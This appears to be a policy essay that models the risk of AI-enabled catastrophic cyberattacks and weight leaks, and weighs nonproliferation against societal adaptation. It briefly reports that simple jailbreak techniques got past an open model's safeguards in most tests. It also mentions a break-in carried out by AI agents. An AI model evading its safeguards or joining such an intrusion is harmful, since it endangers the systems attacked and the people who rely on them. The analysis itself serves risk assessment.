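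The survey's respondents expected AI to increase the chance of a catastrophe far more than Anterola and colleagues do. Much of the difference arises because the survey question assumes AI enables many more people to carry out the hardest attacks, whereas Anterola and colleagues assume nearly all newcomers fail at them. The median expert forecast was that AI would reach the capability described in the survey by 2031, and the median superforecaster forecast was 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think these dates look too late, and can't rule out that a model at the level of Mythos Preview would already qualify if anybody could download it without safeguards.

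### Counting hackers or judging what they can do

Halstead and Righetti's model divides attackers into five classes, from less skilled hackers to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that the class is able to launch a major worm by the chance that at least one member would want to. The chance of an attack is one minus the chance that all five classes fail. The number of attackers is not a separate input, although the chance that at least one member would want to launch a worm rises with the size of the class. Halstead and Righetti write that they might have done better to include the number separately.

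Without that number, we can't calculate the effect of removing attackers. The model also assumes that everyone in a class has the same ability. This is a form of shared uncertainty, which makes shrinking a large class less effective.

The history of worms suggests that a change in hackers' ability can have a larger effect than a change in their number. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. As security improved, many people who could once have launched a large worm no longer could, and states carried out the major attacks of recent years. AI that made the hardest step easy would make those same people capable again.

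Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought that safeguards on AI models would mainly stop less skilled attackers, as Anterola and colleagues also assume. The benefit of safeguards therefore depends on which attackers pose the risk, and the respondents disagreed about that too. Safeguards would prevent much of the danger if it came from newly capable individuals, but little if it came from states that could already launch such an attack or get around the restrictions.

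At a high enough threshold, there are no past successes from which to estimate a rate. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* summarises a July 2026 report that considers an American power grid blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any cyberattack on a grid so far. We can learn almost nothing from the millions of successful frauds each year about whether λ for such a blackout is one in a hundred or one in a million.

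## Restricting access to the weights of dangerous AI models

The forecasts of AI-assisted worms assumed that anybody could download a highly capable model without safeguards. Whether that happens depends on who has the model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a company permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. People can then run copies where nobody can monitor them.

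Here N is the number of people or groups who could use a dangerous model to attempt a catastrophic attack, and p is each one's chance of succeeding in a given year.

### What nonproliferation would restrict

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a policy of nonproliferation for AI. It is meant to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from getting models that could help them cause a catastrophe. For rival great powers they propose deterrence instead, arguing that a state that tried to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

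In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner describes three parts of the policy. Governments would track where advanced AI chips are, which would limit who can train or run the largest models. Companies would guard the weights of dangerous models against theft. They would also build in safeguards that make a model less likely to help an attacker.

Anthropic already restricts access in a similar way. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced one underlying model under two names. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. When Fable's safeguards flag a question, a less capable model often answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

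Customers don't get the weights of either version, so N depends on how many customers could get past the safeguards or the vetting, unless somebody steals the weights or trains a similar model. TechSpot reports that an earlier version, Fable 5, also has monitoring to detect distillation, in which a user trains another model on a large number of the original model's answers. Distillation can pass on some of a model's abilities even if its weights never leave the company.

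Anthropic considered its first model of this class too dangerous for existing safeguards and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released a public version with safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### How far behind open models are

One company's restrictions matter much less once another company releases the weights of a similar model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai had strong abilities of the same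 kind. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

Fasano and the other authors work with Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warning about Z.ai's models. But independent tests also find that open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which suggests that it may be somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. AISI found that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to a closed model released four months before it.

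Estimates for general ability vary more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be more reliable, since developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't immediately let everyone run it on their own computer. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary computer, although people can rent machines that can run it. In August 2025, however, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models within a year.

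### A leak is a success too

The formula for at least one success also applies to leaks. Let M be the number of organisations that hold a model's weights, and q the chance that any one of them leaks the weights in a given year, whether through theft, carelessness or a disgruntled employee. If the holders are independent,

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − q)^M.

If 20 holders each have an independent 5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With two holders it is 9.75%. Over ten years, however, two holders also have a 64% chance of a leak, so a restriction that looks safe for a year may not be safe for a decade. Better security can reduce the risk about as much as having fewer holders. If all 20 kept their copies but each reduced its yearly chance of a leak to 0.5%, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 9.5%.

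The holders' risks of a leak may not be independent, though. If they all store the weights with the same software, one flaw could expose every copy. Suppose such a flaw had a 5% chance of causing a leak each year. Removing 18 of the 20 holders would not reduce that 5%, because the flaw would still expose the remaining two.

Leaking a model's weights sharply increases N, the number of capable attackers. Before a leak, the only people who can misuse the model might be a few customers who deceived the company. Afterwards, anyone who can find a copy and the hardware to run it can try. Some of them will lack the skill or desire to attack, so N is much smaller than the number of downloads, but it could still grow from a few to thousands.

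A deliberate release has the same effect. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai shared GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners for two weeks of safety evaluation and then published the weights. The licence lets anyone use and modify the weights.

Open releases probably limit the value of restrictions more than leaks do at present. If two companies each have a 5% yearly chance of leaking a model's weights, the average wait for a leak is about ten years, but a comparable open-weight model may arrive in six months. Good security can keep the capability restricted only until then. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks does not yet seem to cover open models, so access through them is largely unregulated in the United States.

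### Combining the leak and the attack

To work out the chance of a catastrophe, we need the chance of a leak and the number of capable actors with and without one. Let L be the chance of a leak, N₀ the number of capable actors without a leak, and N₁ the number after one. Then

overall probability = (1 − L) × [1 − (1 − p)^N₀] + L × [1 − (1 − p)^N₁].

If a single success causes the full harm H, the expected harm is H times this probability. The same formula covers a release by a competitor if L is the chance that the weights become public by any route.

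Suppose 20 actors could misuse the model if its weights don't leak and 5,000 could if they do, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per year. Then λ is 0.02 without a leak and 5 with one, so a leak raises the chance of a catastrophe that year from 2% to 99.3%. The table combines these two probabilities, assuming that any leak happens at the start of the year.

| Organisations holding the weights | Chance of a leak | Overall probability | Overall probability if defences cut p tenfold |
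|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 64% | 25% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 11.5% | 4% |

With 20 holders, nearly all the risk comes from a possible leak. Stricter vetting that reduced N₀ from 20 to two would lower the overall probability by less than one percentage point, while cutting the number of holders to two would lower it by 53 points. If leaks could happen at any time of year, attackers would have less time to use the weights, and the overall probability would be 56% with 20 holders and 10% with two.

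Averaging the number of actors before applying the formula overstates the chance that at least one succeeds. With 20 holders, the average of N₀ and N₁, weighted by their probabilities, is about 3,200 actors, which gives 96% instead of 64%. With two holders, the same method gives 40% instead of 11.5%. The error arises for the same reason as in the other cases of shared uncertainty, although the average is correct for additive harm.

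This also applies to the release multipliers in Anterola and colleagues' model of cybercrime. The multipliers can describe the average harm from a release policy, but they can't distinguish harm from a steady stream of attacks from harm due to a small chance of a leak that would enable thousands of attacks.

### When two cuts work better than one

In the table, having fewer holders and having better defences each help considerably on their own. This is not always true, for example when the weights are already public and λ is 50.

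| Policy | λ | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | practically 100% |
| Tenfold cut in N | 5 | 99.3% |
| Tenfold cut in p | 5 | 99.3% |
| Both | 0.5 | 39% |

Limiting access alone would lower the risk by 0.7 percentage points, and so would defences alone. Together they would lower it by 61 points. A government that evaluated each policy separately might therefore reject both. If it adopted one after the other, the second would seem to cause nearly all of the reduction, but only because of the order of adoption.

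The value of access limits therefore depends on whether good defences will exist. A tenfold cut in N lowers the risk by 0.7 percentage points without defences that cut p tenfold, and by 60 points with them. If there is an even chance that somebody else will build those defences, the expected reduction is about 30 points.

If λ is cut tenfold twice, the second cut lowers the overall probability more than the first only when λ starts above about 7.7. If λ starts at 0.5, the first cut lowers the probability from 39% to 5% and the second from 5% to 0.5%. In that case, a government that had already made the first cut might reasonably spend its money on something else.

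A single policy that cut p a hundredfold would also reduce λ from 50 to 0.5. But two policies that each achieve a tenfold cut may be easier, since each further improvement in the same policy tends to be harder than the last. If λ started at 5,000, two tenfold cuts would only reduce it to 50, and an attack would still be practically certain.

The reductions from access limits and defences multiply only if the defences work as well against attackers who still have access as against those who lost it. Suppose novices account for 45 of the 50 expected successes and experts for the other five. Access limits that stop all the novices but no experts reduce λ to 5. Defences that do the same also reduce λ to 5, and combining the two policies reduces it no further. This overlap is a real risk because vetting and security often stop less skilled people first. Defences that stop experts would add much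 more to access limits than defences that stop only novices.

### Using the delay

Toner accepts much of the case for restriction: that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that there are enough bad actors to assume some would try, and that even one success could be disastrous. But she objects to trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of ability. The most advanced models need huge numbers of chips, which governments can track. But the danger from terrorists comes from fixed abilities, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and those become cheaper every year. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to any given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model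 that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $1 million in five years, and far more groups could afford one.

Nuclear weapons have not become easier to make in this way, but Toner imagines a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land is a suspect because soil contains traces of it. A ban would become both more intrusive and less effective. She expects the same of a permanent ban on AI models with a given ability.

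Toner would instead treat the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". While only a few companies have the ability, governments and businesses can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Her examples include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She supports limited restrictions to lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts of what AI will be able to do so that people can start preparing earlier.

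The following calculation illustrates why both delay and preparation are needed. As before, λ is 0.02 a year while access is restricted and 5 a year once the weights are public. Suppose defences take six months to build and then cut p a hundredfold, which lowers λ from 5 to 0.05 a year.

| Policy | Expected successes in five years | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weights public now, no new defences | 25 | practically 100% |
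| Six-month delay, no new defences | 22.5 | practically 100% |
| Weights public now, defences ready in six months | 2.7 | 93% |
| Six-month delay, defences ready in six months | 0.24 | 21% |

The delay alone barely reduces the five-year risk, because attackers still have four and a half years. Without the delay, defences still leave attackers six months to use the model against an unprepared society, and with these inputs the chance of a successful attack is 34% in each of those months.

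A delay helps much less if it ends before the defences are ready. If they took a year to build, a six-month delay would lower the five-year risk only from 99.4% to 93%. If they were ready on time but cut p only tenfold, the five-year risk would still be 90%. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too difficult, and that somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She would not be optimistic if several dangerous abilities arrived within a few years.

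Defenders have had some time to prepare, and they have used it to find 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anybody until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. A published fix can also help attackers before users install it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Faster updates would give attackers less time to do this, whether or not the model's weights were public.

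Access limits can also hinder defence, because defenders need the best models too. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promises $35 million in credits to help organisations find and fix flaws in open-source software, and wider access for vetted defenders. Suppose wider access let in more impostors, raising N₀ from 20 to 200, but the defenders' work cut p tenfold for every attacker. The yearly risk without a leak would still be 2%, and the risk after a leak would fall from 99.3% to 39%. If the extra defenders did not reduce p, the risk without a leak would rise to 18%.

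### Defence without strict controls

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made a case similar to Toner's in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that controls on which models companies build and release become less feasible as more companies become able to build such models, and that these controls block useful applications as well as harmful ones. They therefore want societies to complement controls by reducing the harm that a given ability would cause once it has spread.

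The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of controls. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. A breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it overnight, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences. In the formula, L would become 1 while p stayed as high as before.

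Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about freedom. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading for long, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even access to models on companies' servers. They might then need to control which research people could publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures where they would stop. The two are less worried about modest measures, such as testing models before release, and accept that limits on access might help for a short time.

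Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence that defence can work comes from computer security. Automated tools that anybody could download have long found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems they were testing, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that teenagers could bring down major websites for a time in the early days of the internet, and expect that AI may upset the balance between attackers and defenders again. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies would be especially exposed. This history supports the claim that p can fall after a technology spreads, but attackers did a lot of damage in the early years.

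The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* similarly predicts that AI security will resemble fraud prevention, with constant monitoring and improvement, more than nuclear nonproliferation. The comparison works well for harms that add up, since a bank can survive many small frauds and learn from them. It is less helpful for a catastrophe that takes only one successful attack.

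Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same approach to biology, where governments can make it harder for attackers to get dangerous materials. This would also work against people who never use AI. They admit that the American government has been slow to invest in such measures, because they require new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. A plan that depends on these defences therefore has to allow for the possibility that they won't be built.

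### The benefits of open weights

Defenders of open models also make the stronger claim that releasing the weights can itself improve security. During a break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stopped the attack could stop millions more, according to The Next Web. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

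The break-in shows that an open model can be useful to a defender with skilled staff, but not whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. In the earlier example, opening the weights raises the number of capable actors from 20 to 5,000, so p would have to fall 250-fold to keep λ the same. If open models helped defenders cut p only tenfold, λ would rise from 0.02 to 0.5, and the yearly risk from 2% to 39%.

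Open weights have other benefits that the formula doesn't include. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and rely on it not to change. Some safety research also requires the weights. Open models are often cheaper too, for attackers as well as other users. On cyber tasks that both models always completed, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed model it roughly matched cost $15.17.

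### What each side assumes about λ

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument depends on λ being low while access is restricted and high once dangerous models spread. If λ stayed well below one even after they spread, a catastrophe would be unlikely with or without restriction, although restriction could still be worthwhile if the harm was large enough. The argument also depends on the restriction lasting. With weights spreading in about six months, the restriction would have to cover the other companies able to train such models, including Chinese ones, to make much difference over five years.

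The adaptation strategy that Toner and others support works only if defences bring λ well below one after the models have spread. If λ would be 50 without preparation, cutting p tenfold still leaves a catastrophe almost certain, and survival becomes likely only if p falls at least a hundredfold. Defenders also need enough time to make that cut. Toner also supports limited delay, so her position is less vulnerable on this point than a plan that relies on defence alone.

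People who favour open weights may assume that λ stays low even when anybody can download the model, because few people want to cause a catastrophe, attacks remain difficult, or defenders benefit more than attackers. Or they may assume that λ is already so high that restrictions can't help. This second argument is weaker, because a restriction that is useless by itself may still make good defences sufficient. Toner also objects that showing restrictions would fail doesn't reduce the danger.

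Published estimates of λ for particular catastrophes are much lower than 50. Righetti's central estimate for an AI-assisted epidemic was about 0.01 a year. The median expert forecast for a $10 billion worm, which assumed that anybody could download the necessary AI, implies about 0.53 a year. At either level, restricting access or improving defences would substantially reduce the yearly risk, even without the other. Over ten years, the worm forecast implies a λ of about 5.3. Cutting either N or p tenfold would then leave a 41% chance of at least one such worm, and cutting both tenfold would leave a 5% chance.
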